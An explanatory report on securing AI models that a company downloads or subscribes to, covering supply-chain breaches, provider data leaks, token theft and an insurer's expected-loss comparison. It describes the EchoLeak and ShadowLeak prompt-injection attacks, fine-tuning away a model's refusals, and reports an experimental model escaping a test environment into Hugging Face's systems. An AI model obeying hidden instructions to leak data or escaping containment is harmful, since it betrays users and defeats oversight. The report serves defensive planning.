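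The software that runs the model is another target. In early 2026, attackers used a compromised dependency to publish a malicious release of LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to language models. The release stole cloud credentials and the keys to other systems. To measure how much software an AI system can depend on, Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference set of 48 open-source projects. Those projects depended on 11,508 packages, which contained nearly four times as many lines of code as the projects themselves. The set also covers data collection and training, so a company that only runs a downloaded model would need a fraction of these packages, though that fraction will still include many that nobody at the company chose.

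The hub belongs in the threat model too, because in July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to preliminary accounts cited by the Atlantic Council.

Fabrikam can draw the hub as an external party, with a trust boundary where the download enters the company. Under STRIDE, the modeller then considers spoofing of the hub and tampering with the download. A hash check can detect the tampering. When Nathanson and colleagues changed a single byte in one part of a model, their loading policy blocked the model. But someone who controls the hub can replace both the file and the hash displayed beside it, so the hash should come from a separate channel, such as the developer's own website, or be verified by a signature. Fabrikam should also keep its own copy of the version it tested instead of downloading the latest one whenever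 a server restarts.

### Models with several parents

Many of the models on hubs are made from other models. Hugging Face has over 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to longform.social's account of *Two Loops*. A developer can fine-tune a base model by changing all its weights, or by leaving them alone and training a small additional file called an adapter. Merging combines the weights of several models. Distillation trains a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher. Models can also be compressed by storing their weights less precisely, and the compressed version often keeps the original name. Fabrikam's download could be a compressed merge of two fine-tuned models, one of which was distilled from a teacher that its developer never mentioned.

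Cesarano and Monperrus argue that this ancestry makes the defences used for ordinary software ineffective. If a program has a reproducible build, anyone with the source code can recompile it and compare hashes to detect tampering. Training can't be repeated exactly, because processors run calculations in varying orders and the resulting rounding differences compound over millions of steps. Even an honest second run produces different weights, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering. A model's hash identifies the file but can't be used to check how it was made.

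Attestation frameworks such as SLSA and in-toto add signed statements about how a file was made. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that this only shifts trust to the signer, since an attacker who controls the training machines can produce a poisoned model with valid signatures. They add that these frameworks represent repeatable steps in which each product has one parent, whereas a merged or distilled model has several, often from different organisations.

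The claim about single parents is the weakest part of the argument. Ordinary programs have many parents too, as the 11,508 packages behind their own reference set show. Nor does the number of parents determine whether anyone can check the result. Suppose someone merges models with weights *a* and *b* by taking a weighted average:

*w* = α*a* + (1 − α)*b*.

Anyone who has both parents, the value of α and the same merging software can recompute *w* and compare hashes. A fine-tuned model with a single base model can't be checked this way, because the training step isn't repeatable. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest a similar remedy, using hashes for the repeatable steps, such as compression, and keeping attestation for the training. They also report that the LiteLLM attack involved malicious files with valid signatures, so this problem isn't unique to models.

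Their argument is stronger where the developer doesn't declare the parents. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, released its Composer 2 model and later disclosed that it had started from Kimi, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as Semafor reports in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. Distillation can be even harder to spot, because the student need not contain any of the teacher's weights. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), three US security agencies, accuse six Chinese developers, including Alibaba and Moonshot, of training models on the outputs of American ones without permission. If the agencies are right, some of the most widely copied models on the hub have undeclared parents.

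Missing lineage records become a security problem when someone finds a fault in a dataset or model that other models were built from. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified over 1,000 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images. It recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible, but no software tracked which models those were, so nobody could produce a complete list. A backdoor in a popular base model would cause the same problem, and the owners of models derived from it might never hear about it.

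Fabrikam can't reconstruct an ancestry that others have hidden, but it can prefer a model that comes directly from its developer over a merge by an unknown user, and it can record the exact base version, adapters and compression that it uses. Fabrikam also needs this record for the model to work properly, because an adapter loaded onto a different base version behaves unpredictably.

### Rehearsal and upkeep

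Anyone who knows which downloaded model Fabrikam uses can download it too and test hidden instructions on it, outside Fabrikam's query limits and logs. To do this with a model trained in-house, an attacker would first have to steal or copy it. The test is imperfect if Fabrikam has fine-tuned the model or added its own instructions and filters, because the attacker doesn't have those, but an attack that works on the public version is still worth trying on Fabrikam's.

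An attacker can also train away a public model's safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a congressional investigation cites a case in which this cut a model's refusal rate from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent, at an estimated cost of $4,400. An organisation therefore can't assume that a copy uploaded by a third party refuses the same requests as the original.

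The provider of a subscribed model would respond to such problems, but nobody can remotely repair or recall a downloaded one. After a trial on their own organisation's language-model platform, Nathanson and colleagues concluded that documentation should separate the developer's work from the deployer's, because the developer controls the training while the deployer runs and patches the serving software. As the deployer, Fabrikam needs someone to follow security notices for that software, filter the model's inputs and outputs, and keep logs.

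Customers who run a model on a rented server may still have to evaluate it themselves. According to Just Security, Microsoft's documentation says that models the company doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and leaves customers to evaluate their risk and safety.

Monitoring has to cover more than whether the server is running. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a system whose answers get worse after three changes in the same two weeks: a new search index, a stricter filter and an edited set of instructions. No dashboard shows a problem, and the team can't tell which change is responsible. They recommend labelling each answer with the versions of the model, instructions, index and filters that produced it. This adds storage and work, but after an attack Fabrikam could also use the labels to work out which answers to distrust. A downloaded model has an advantage here because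 it stays the same until the organisation replaces it.

### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, and compared the models' adoption with the spread of cheap Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. They argue that models will be harder to trace than equipment because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

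The chairmen also warn that a model brings its developers' priorities and choices into a company's operations, and that cheap models can create a lasting dependence on China. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), their recommendations include a standard for recording where models come from, an AI bill of materials, systematic testing of Chinese models, and a ban on using them in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Smalley that companies will ignore security to get a lower initial cost.

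Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had answered part of this in May, when he said that Airbnb gives no data to Chinese companies and isn't a customer of Alibaba, whose Qwen model it uses (Bloomberg, *Airbnb’s Chesky Says US is ‘Misunderstanding’ Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). This is consistent with the committees' own finding, in Bot Mutiny, that Airbnb runs its customised Qwen models on US-based infrastructure. In a July letter to DoorDash, the chairmen also acknowledged that such models can offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and more customisation (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

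Other objections predate the report and respond to earlier proposals for a ban. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, would require safety testing for all models, whatever their origin. JP Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, asks how a ban would apply to a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved. He also points out that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate a break-in at the company after hosted models blocked the work. Schnapper-Casteras is general counsel of a venture capital firm that invests in AI, and such firms benefit from cheap models. According to the Just Security article, which favours restrictions based on published tests, a rushed ban would fail because no law can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

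Chesky's reply and the chairmen's warning largely address different threats. Running a model on servers the company controls keeps customer data from the developer, provided the surrounding software is sound, but it does not change behaviour the model learned in training. The comparison with Huawei also holds only in part. DoorDash told the committees that replacing a Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses to another model almost immediately. Removing network equipment took years. However, DoorDash knows which models it runs, while a company that buys a product containing a renamed model may not.

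A publisher's nationality is a crude guide to these risks. A ban on Chinese models would not stop an American publisher from planting a trigger or an impostor from uploading a malicious file. The ban could still reduce exposure to one government's influence, which may justify strict rules for defence systems. For an ordinary company like Fabrikam, the recommendations on provenance and testing are more useful because they apply to any model it downloads.

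## Securing a subscribed model

When Fabrikam pays for the assistant in its accounting software, it doesn't have to secure a training pipeline, store weights or run a model server. The threats to those parts remain, because a backdoor in the provider's model would work just as well against Fabrikam, but only the provider can deal with them. Fabrikam can't examine the training data, test the weights or inspect the servers, so it has to judge the provider's security from outside.

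In return, Fabrikam gets simpler repairs, because a provider can fix a fault once for all its customers. In a 2026 notice about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's e-mail and documents, Microsoft said it had already fixed the problem and added, "There is no action for users of this service to take." Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, a 2026 notice about another flaw, also requires no action from customers. But customers can't check such a repair and may never learn whether anyone used the flaw against them before it was fixed.

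Fabrikam's diagram should still show what the provider holds, because few STRIDE categories apply to an external party. Fabrikam can add the flow of prompts to the provider, a data store for the prompts and documents the provider keeps, and another for the credentials that let the assistant open Fabrikam's files. The modeller then has to consider tampering, disclosure and denial of service for each, even where Fabrikam can't prevent them.

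### Prompts and documents held by the provider

A request can reveal far more than the user typed, because the application adds earlier messages and retrieved documents to the user's question. If a manager at Fabrikam asks why a customer's orders have fallen, the provider may receive that customer's whole file.

The provider may keep this text to show users their chat history, investigate abuse or fix faults, and may also train later models on it. Fabrikam has to ask about storage and training separately, because a provider that never trains on customers' data may still store it for weeks. Deleting stored prompts also doesn't undo any training already done on them. Both policies can differ between the consumer and business versions of the same product.

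Some providers offer zero data retention, a promise not to store prompts. Researchers at the security company Dragos tested such promises between July and November 2026, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). They sent about two million prompts containing unique web links and login credentials, then watched for anyone using them. Each link or credential appeared in only one place, so any use of it meant that somebody had read that prompt.

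The researchers found that attackers had been stealing data from three companies that host models, in one case since mid-July. None of the three knew until the researchers told them. Some of the stolen requests carried the zero-retention setting, but deleting a prompt after processing doesn't protect it from an attacker who copies it on arrival. In the largest breach, the attacker also obtained requests that the provider had rejected before a model ran, which suggests that the attacker copied requests as they arrived.

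Other prompts leaked without a break-in. A Chinese AI lab, which the researchers did not name, opened the links in more than half of the bait prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. Prompts sent to American companies that resold the lab's models had the same result. An opened link doesn't prove that the lab stored the prompt or trained on it, but at least one prompt was kept. Somebody posted its link in a workplace chat 24 days after the researchers had sent it, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes.

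OpenRouter, a gateway that passes customers' requests to other providers, responded by dropping three providers and removing 125 endpoints (the addresses that receive requests) from its zero-retention list. The Dragos test is better evidence than a provider's own description of its practices because the researchers observed what happened to the prompts, but it doesn't give a failure rate for the whole market.

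The surest way to protect sensitive data is to send less of it to the model. As with training data, Fabrikam can replace names and account numbers before a request leaves its network, and here it can also restore them in the answer. This works well for fields in a fixed format but less well for a salesperson's notes, where a remark about "the bakery that burned down in March" can identify a customer without a name.

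### Separation between customers

A subscribed model usually serves many customers from the same machines and weights. One customer's text can't reach another customer through the weights unless the provider trains on it. The surrounding software has to keep each customer's chat histories, stored files, search indexes and cached answers separate.

The provider's internal tools often bypass these divisions. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes how, in October 2026, someone used internal credentials at Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open-weight models, to reach keys and other secrets in a number of customers' accounts. Fabrikam could test some of the separation by storing an invented customer's file in one account and asking about it from another. If the invented name doesn't appear in the answer, that route is probably closed, but the test doesn't cover the tools that the provider's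 staff use.

### The provider's own suppliers

A provider also passes customers' data to companies that the customer has never dealt with. OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to track use of the website for its developer service. On November 9, 2025, Mixpanel discovered that an attacker had exported a dataset containing the names, e-mail addresses, approximate locations and account IDs of some OpenAI customers. In *Mixpanel Breach Exposes Limited OpenAI API User Analytics Data*, Apostol attributes the breach to a text-message phishing campaign.

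OpenAI reported in *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) that the attacker obtained no chats, passwords or payment details. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and warned customers that criminals could use the stolen data to write convincing phishing messages. In December it clarified that the incident had also affected some ChatGPT users, including people who had submitted help tickets.

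OpenAI stresses that nobody breached its own systems. The defences that failed were those of Mixpanel, an analytics supplier, but OpenAI had chosen to give Mixpanel names and e-mail addresses along with usage figures. OpenAI's customers had no part in that choice and could have limited the damage only by giving less identifying information when they opened their accounts.

A better-documented case from 2026 exposed the conversations themselves. Notion, which makes workplace software with a built-in assistant, used Fireworks to classify chats for Insights, a feature that shows customers how they use AI. Notion (2026) reports that the data exposed at Fireworks included transcripts of these chats. The incident affected fewer than 1 percent of Notion's workspaces, and most of the transcripts had no label identifying the writer or workspace. But the text could still contain secrets, so Notion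 told affected customers to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into the assistant.

Fireworks had suffered two breaches. On October 6 it discovered that its internal credentials had been misused. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that attackers got in again on October 24 through a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' development machines. That company was a supplier to Notion's supplier, and few of Notion's customers could have known it was involved. Uber and Cursor also traced incidents to Fireworks, though David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three.

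Fireworks keeps no data from live requests to its models by default and has found no evidence that attackers reached that traffic, according to the Chinese news report *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (Yang, 2026). The attackers did reach parts of some customers' datasets. A promise not to keep data from live requests may therefore not cover files that the customer, or the customer's software vendor, stores elsewhere with the same provider.

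The failed controls belonged to Fireworks and its host, but Notion had decided to send them chats for a secondary feature. Fireworks alerted Notion on the evening of November 2, and Notion cut the connection by the next morning. At that point the affected data seemed to contain only synthetic test material. Fireworks said on November 6 that it might include customer data, and Notion contacted the affected customers on November 9, more than a month after Fireworks had discovered the first breach.

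### Access tokens held by connected products

An assistant is more useful if it can access a company's other systems. To allow this, an employee or administrator usually grants it an OAuth token, a digital pass that lets one product act inside another without a password. A thief who steals the token from the supplier can enter the customer's systems without attacking the model or the customer's login page.

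This happened in August 2025 to companies that used Drift, a website chatbot from the sales-software company Salesloft. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* traces the theft to intruders who had entered Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code-storage service, as early as March. They later got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens that connected the chatbot to customers' other software. When the article was published, Salesloft had not explained how they entered either system.

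Between August 8 and 18, the attackers used the tokens to export records from customers' accounts at Salesforce, whose software stores sales and support data. They searched the records for passwords and keys. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers didn't need a flaw in Salesforce's platform. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on August 20. On August 28, Google warned that attackers might have taken every token connected to Drift, including those for e-mail.

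Cloudflare (2025), a network-services company that had Drift on its website, published a detailed account from the customer's side. The attackers first entered its Salesforce account on August 12, and on August 17 they copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare heard about the problem on August 23. Customers sometimes paste access tokens into support cases when they ask for help, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own tokens in the stolen text. It replaced all of them and saw no sign of misuse.

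Salesloft didn't notice the intruders for months and failed to protect the tokens, but Cloudflare accepted that it was "responsible for the choice of tools we use". Cloudflare could have limited what the chatbot's token gave access to, since a program that greets website visitors probably doesn't need to export every support case. It now recommends giving each connection only the access it needs, accepting connections only from known network addresses, and watching for large exports.

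Cloudflare also began replacing these tokens every week. The attackers had access for about four and a half days before the theft, so a weekly replacement would have had roughly a two-in-three chance of falling within that period. Even then, it might not have stopped the theft, because intruders inside Drift could have taken the new token too.

Fabrikam's own key to a model service is also valuable, because criminals resell access to models and leave the owner with the bill. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day and up to $1 million in total, according to Greig. Another product may also store the key. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) describes a breach at a coding tool that may have exposed the keys of 1.4 percent of its users. Using a separate key for each application, with a spending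 limit, reduces the cost of a theft and makes it easier to trace.

### Limiting what the model can read and do

Prompt injection remains a threat with a subscribed model, and an attack can reach more data when the product is connected to e-mail and internal files. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, later named EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an e-mail containing disguised instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that e-mail along with internal files and send confidential details to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything.

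The researchers got past each of Microsoft's safeguards against this. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a filter for incoming instructions, another for outgoing links, and a list of sites that the application could contact. All of these belonged to Microsoft. The company completed its repair in May and published the flaw on June 11. For about four months after Microsoft received the report, customers had a serious vulnerability in their systems that they could neither see nor fix.

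Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection extracting data from an AI system in commercial use. Researchers did this in a demonstration, however, and Microsoft knew of no attack on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

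Customers could still control how much Copilot could read. Copilot can open whatever the employee using it can open, including old folders shared with the whole company. Fabrikam should therefore review file permissions before it switches on an assistant. It could also keep e-mail from outsiders away from any session that can read confidential files. Reddy and Gujral recommend a similar separation but concede that the assistant may then overlook relevant information.

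As with a downloaded model, limiting what the assistant can do also limits the damage. For example, it could draft refunds for someone to approve but not pay them. If Fabrikam builds its own application on a provider's model, it can filter what goes in and out, such as by removing links to unfamiliar sites from every answer. With a finished product, it may have only the settings that the vendor offers. Filters are worth having, but EchoLeak got past filtering because the e-mail read like an ordinary business request.

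After an attack, the right logs help establish what happened. Researchers demonstrated ShadowLeak, an attack similar to EchoLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, and it succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests. The data left from the provider's servers, not the user's computer, so the customer's own network logs might have contained no trace of it. Before signing, Fabrikam should find out whether the subscription includes a log of the documents the assistant opens and the outside addresses it contacts. Fabrikam also has to protect these logs, since they may contain the same confidential text as the prompts.

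### Model changes that the customer did not make

A provider can replace a subscribed model overnight, or change the filters and instructions around it. An update might improve the model's arithmetic but also make it more likely to follow an instruction hidden in an invoice. Intermediaries can make changes too. The Dragos researchers found one router that quietly passed some requests on to a marketplace of other sellers, and one seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt.

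Some providers let customers pin a version by requesting a particular release of the model by name instead of the newest one. This gives Fabrikam time to test a new release before switching. But providers eventually retire old versions, and the filters used with a pinned model may still change. For the assistant in Fabrikam's accounting software, the vendor decides whether to pin a version.

Fabrikam can detect many changes by running the same set of test questions every week and comparing the answers. Suppose the set contains 500 sales notes that the assistant has to classify. After an update, the assistant gets 20 notes wrong that it used to get right, and 8 right that it used to get wrong. If the update had made the model neither better nor worse, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would occur about 4 percent of the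 time. That is rare enough to justify looking at the 20 notes. A model can also give different answers to the same question without any update, so Fabrikam should first run the set several times to see how much the results normally vary.

The test set should include hostile documents as well as ordinary work. If none of 50 hostile documents succeeds, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be almost 6 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Fabrikam should keep the test documents private, because a vendor that saw them could adjust its filters to them.

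### Outages and leaving a provider

A security incident at a supplier often causes an outage for its customers. In November 2026 an attacker obtained credentials that customers had stored with Airbyte, a service that moves data between business systems. Airbyte took its cloud service offline to contain the attack and restored most of it on November 19 and 20, about three days after the intrusion. Some connections were still down in early December (Tricot, 2026, *What happened in our November cybersecurity incident*). Salesloft also took Drift offline, and Notion disabled Insights. Customers had no say in these decisions, though the decisions were sensible.

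Fabrikam should therefore decide in advance how it will work without the assistant. It could go back to a written rule for flagging sales and have staff check the rest by hand. A contract with a second provider would be a better backup, but it would also give another company access to Fabrikam's data.

Fabrikam needs an exit plan for a longer break. It should keep its own copies of its instructions, test questions, logs and any examples used for fine-tuning, because the provider may not let it take the fine-tuned weights. It also needs a list of every token and key to cancel, which it can also use to disconnect quickly in an emergency. David reports that Uber cut its data connections to Fireworks on the day it heard of the breach, but that someone had read drivers' licence data two days earlier.

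### Services that nobody approved

Employees can also subscribe on their own. If a salesperson pastes a customer list into a personal chatbot account, the list is shared under consumer terms that Fabrikam never reviewed, and Fabrikam has no record of the disclosure and no way to delete the data. The risk grows if the employee connects the chatbot to a company account.

Attackers breached Vercel, a hosting company, by compromising a small AI tool's Google access and using it to take over a Vercel employee's account, according to Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026). Trend Micro traces the intrusion to malware at the tool's maker, Context.ai, in about February 2026, and reports that the intrusion exposed settings from a limited number of Vercel customers' projects. An approved tool could have caused the same breach, but a security team that knows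 about a tool can limit its access and revoke its token.

Fabrikam can require an administrator's approval before any outside product connects to company accounts, and block the services it considers most dangerous. Employees can still use blocked services on their private phones, but they have much less reason to if Fabrikam offers an approved assistant that does the job well.

### What audits, certificates and contracts establish

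Since customers can't inspect a provider themselves, they rely on documents. The most common is a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses a service company's controls against published criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, confidentiality and other properties.

| Document | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 report | The controls had a suitable design on a given date | Whether they worked in practice |
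| SOC 2 Type 2 report | The auditor tested the controls over a period of months and listed any failures | Later changes and anything outside the report's scope |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | The company manages security risks by a recognised method, within a stated scope | How well a particular product resists attack |
| Summary of a penetration test | What hired testers found in a limited time | Weaknesses they missed or had no permission to look for |
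| Contract | What the provider has promised and what the customer can claim | Whether the provider keeps its promises |

Fabrikam should read the scope of a SOC 2 report before its conclusion. The report can leave out the controls of the provider's own suppliers, such as a company like the one that hosted Fireworks' development machines. It can also list controls that the auditor assumed customers would carry out, such as removing former employees' accounts. If Fabrikam doesn't carry out those controls, it can't rely on the auditor's conclusion. These documents don't normally show whether the model contains a backdoor or how often prompt injection succeeds.

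A contract can cover more of the risks of a subscribed model. Fabrikam can ask for terms on data retention and training, a list of suppliers with notice of new ones, notice of model changes, access to logs, and deletion of its data when the contract ends. A small buyer will often have to accept standard terms, but it can compare them between providers. Compensation for a breach won't make a customer's file confidential again, and many contracts cap the amount.

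Breach-reporting deadlines also help less than they seem to, because they usually start when the supplier notices the breach. Intruders had been in Salesloft's GitHub account for about five months before they used the stolen tokens. Customers can also wait for details after the supplier discovers a breach. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, but did not share the affected dataset until November 25, 16 days after discovering the attack.

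Fabrikam can check one promise by running a small version of the Dragos test. It would place a unique, fake login in a few prompts and set an alert for any attempt to use it. An attempt would be strong evidence that somebody had read the prompt and misused it. If nothing happened, Fabrikam would learn much less, because a thief might recognise the login as fake, ignore it or wait before using it.

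## One application compared under the three arrangements

Suppose an insurer wants software that reads the documents claimants send in and recommends either payment or investigation. One of its employees, a claims adjuster, makes the final decision. The insurer has a harder problem than Fabrikam, whose files come from its own salespeople, because members of the public write these documents and some of them want to cheat the insurer.

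Many insurers face a choice like this. EIOPA (2026), the European Union's insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds used generative AI, mostly in trials, for tasks such as extracting data from invoices and medical reports. They relied heavily on outside suppliers, either buying finished products or building on models that others had trained.

### The system drawn three times

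Part of the data flow diagram is the same under all three arrangements. Claimants, who are external parties, upload letters, photographs, invoices and medical reports to a web portal, which writes them to a document store. A recommendation process reads these documents and sends its result to an adjuster. If the adjuster approves the claim, a payment process instructs the bank. A trust boundary runs between the claimants and the portal.

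Suppose first that the insurer trains its own classifier, a model that sorts claims into "pay" and "investigate". A program turns each claim into fields such as type of injury and amount claimed. The insurer should define these fields first, as *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) recommends, so that the same wording means the same thing in every claim. Adjusters' past decisions flow from the claims database into a store of labelled examples, through a training process, and into a model registry that supplies the recommendation process. Another trust boundary separates the claims department, which creates the labels, from the team that trains the model. This year's decisions become next year's labels, so the path is a loop. Adjusters' honest mistakes also enter the training data, where a fraud that nobody noticed is labelled as a genuine claim.

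With a downloaded language model, the diagram gains an external party, the hub that supplies the model. The download crosses a trust boundary into a store for the base model. A fine-tuning process trains the base model on past claims and saves new weights, which the insurer runs on its own server. The model reads whole documents and writes a recommendation with reasons, and the adjuster may copy those reasons into a letter to the claimant. A connector, software that lets the model query other systems, looks up the claimant's policy and earlier claims.

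*Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) describes a similar system for warranty claims. Its fine-tuned model suggested corrective actions that closely matched what claims staff had done. That is encouraging, but a model that matches their past decisions will also repeat their mistakes.

When the insurer subscribes to a model, the training path moves to the provider's side of the diagram. The insurer's application combines the new documents with instructions and a few similar past claims, then sends everything across a trust boundary to the provider. The provider's side needs a process for the model, a store for any prompts the provider keeps, and an external party for each of the provider's own suppliers. The connector now uses an access token that lets the provider's service search the insurer's files. The recommendation returns across the same boundary.

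The supply arrangement determines only part of the design. *LLM in the Middle* describes a system by its life-cycle stage, its use and seven design choices, such as where prompts originate, which resources the model can reach, and whether it keeps learning from feedback. Whichever arrangement the insurer picks, claimants write the input and the insurer decides which files the connector can open.

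### Eight threats

The table shows whether each threat is present and, after the semicolon, who can reduce it.

| Threat | Classifier trained in-house | Downloaded language model | Subscribed language model | Evidence the insurer could obtain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned labels | Present; insurer | Present in both the fine-tuning data and the original training data; insurer for the former, developer for the latter | Present in the provider's training data; provider | An audit of its own labels; for other data, mostly the supplier's statements |
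| Crafted claim document | Present as forgery or evasion; insurer | Present, including prompt injection; insurer | Present, including prompt injection; insurer and provider | Results of its own tests with hostile documents |
| Malicious model file | Present if someone can replace the stored model; insurer | Present; insurer, hub and developer | Present only on the provider's machines; provider | Scans, hashes and signatures; from a provider, an audit report |
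| Leakage of past claims through answers | Slight, because the answer is only a category; insurer | Present, through memorised claims and the connector; insurer | Present, through retrieved claims; insurer and provider | Tests that plant invented claims and then ask about them |
| Theft of weights | Present; insurer | Present for the fine-tuned weights; insurer | Present, but mainly the provider's loss; provider | Its own access and transfer logs; from a provider, an audit report |
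| Breach at the provider | Absent if the insurer owns the servers | Absent if the insurer owns the servers | Present; provider, and insurer by sending less data | Audit reports, breach notices and planted logins |
| Unannounced model change | Absent if the insurer controls its registry | Absent if the insurer keeps its own copy | Present; provider, and insurer by pinning a version | A fixed set of test claims, run regularly |
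| Connector with too many permissions | Absent, because the model has no connector | Present; insurer | Present; insurer and provider | A list of permissions and a log of files opened |

Crafted documents are the hardest of these threats to avoid by changing supplier. The British insurer Aviva stopped record levels of claims fraud in 2025, and fraudsters increasingly used AI-generated images and documents (O'Hanlon, 2026, *Aviva stops 'record levels of claims fraud' as AI is abused*). A convincing fake invoice can fool the adjuster and any of the three models, whereas a hidden instruction in the invoice can work only on a language model. The in-house version is still exposed to prompt injection if the insurer uses a language model to fill in the classifier's fields, because a hidden instruction can change what the classifier receives.

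A company that trains its own models can still expose their weights and run a malicious file. Datadog describes a researcher who created a fake organisation in a company's name on a public model repository. Employees joined it and uploaded private models, which the researcher could then read and alter. The researcher hid remote-control software in one of them and took control of an employee's machine when the employee ran the model.

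For the downloaded version, the insurer should refuse files that can run code and also check the tokenizer against the developer's original before training the model on its claims. ControlPlane, a security consultancy, warns that an attacker can tamper with the tokenizer even in models that use safer formats such as safetensors. The tampering survives fine-tuning, so the insurer should repeat the check after training.

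The server also needs protection. *OllamaDrama* (2026) presents a decoy server for measuring attacks on exposed language models, and describes the interface of Ollama, a common program for running them. Besides answering prompts, the interface can list the models on a machine, reveal their prompt templates, delete them and send their weights to a remote registry. If the insurer leaves such an interface open to the internet without a login, an outsider may be able to take the fine-tuned weights and any details of past claims memorised in them.

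Excessive permissions can lead to similar damage without any software flaw. According to CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, attackers exploited no vulnerability in 83 percent of the privilege-escalation incidents in Verizon's annual study of breaches. They often relied on excessive permissions, misconfigured systems or stolen credentials. The figure covers all kinds of software, but limiting permissions applies here too. The connector should be able to open only the current claimant's file and a selection of past claims with the names removed, and it should have no access to the payment process.

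The insurer can produce most of the evidence for the in-house version itself. For a subscription, it should negotiate access to evidence before signing. The law firm Kennedys recommends audit rights and a promise to cooperate with regulators' inquiries. The insurer can also log every prompt and output, which *Generative AI EU Market Survey* (Mitton and Smith, 2026) suggests as a way to check a model that the company cannot inspect internally.

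Records of model changes may matter to regulators too. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reports that US regulators are examining who can challenge a model's output and whether insurers document what happens after a system or vendor changes. An insurer that runs the same test claims every week would have a dated record to show them.

Evidence about breaches at providers may also become easier to get. OpenRouter, the gateway that dropped three providers after the Dragos test, is adapting the planted-secret method for continuous use, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Endpoints that lost their zero-retention status must pass validation to regain it.

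### An illustrative expected loss

The eight threats are easier to compare by expected loss, which is the chance that an event happens in a year multiplied by its cost. The table combines the threats into three events, and all the probabilities and costs below are illustrative.

| Event | Cost | Classifier trained in-house | Downloaded language model | Subscribed language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
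| Someone steals claim files from the insurer's systems | $4 million | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| Someone steals claim files from the provider | $4 million | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Someone manipulates the model and obtains wrongful payments | $600,000 | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| **Expected loss per year** | | **$260,000** | **$290,000** | **$210,000** |

Every version has a claims database, which accounts for a 2 percent chance of theft from the insurer's systems. Training and hosting a model add 3 percentage points to that chance, because they require more machines and more copies of the claims. The language models are more likely to be manipulated because of prompt injection.

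On these numbers the subscription is safest, but that result depends on the chance of theft from the provider. Call this chance *p*, and call the extra chance from training and hosting *q*. The downloaded and subscribed versions are otherwise identical in the table, so the difference between their expected losses is

*L*(subscribed) − *L*(downloaded) = $4 million × (*p* − *q*).

With *p* at 1 percent and *q* at 3 percent, the subscription saves $80,000 a year. Its expected loss exceeds the classifier's once *p* passes 2.25 percent, and the downloaded model's once *p* passes 3 percent. Raising *p* from 1 to 4 percent therefore takes the subscription from the lowest expected loss of the three to the highest, at $330,000.

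The insurer can't look up *p*. Even Moore's *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026), Dragos's account of its test, gives no annual rate for a particular provider.

The insurer has more influence over the cost of a theft. If it removed names and account numbers before sending documents, and a theft from the provider then cost only $1 million, the subscription would have the lowest expected loss until *p* passed 9 percent. In this example, sending less data would help the insurer choose an arrangement more than a better estimate of *p* would.

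The calculation also leaves out subscription fees and salaries. The $80,000 difference in expected loss might not pay for one experienced security engineer, so the cost of the defences could easily outweigh it.

### The argument that buying is safer

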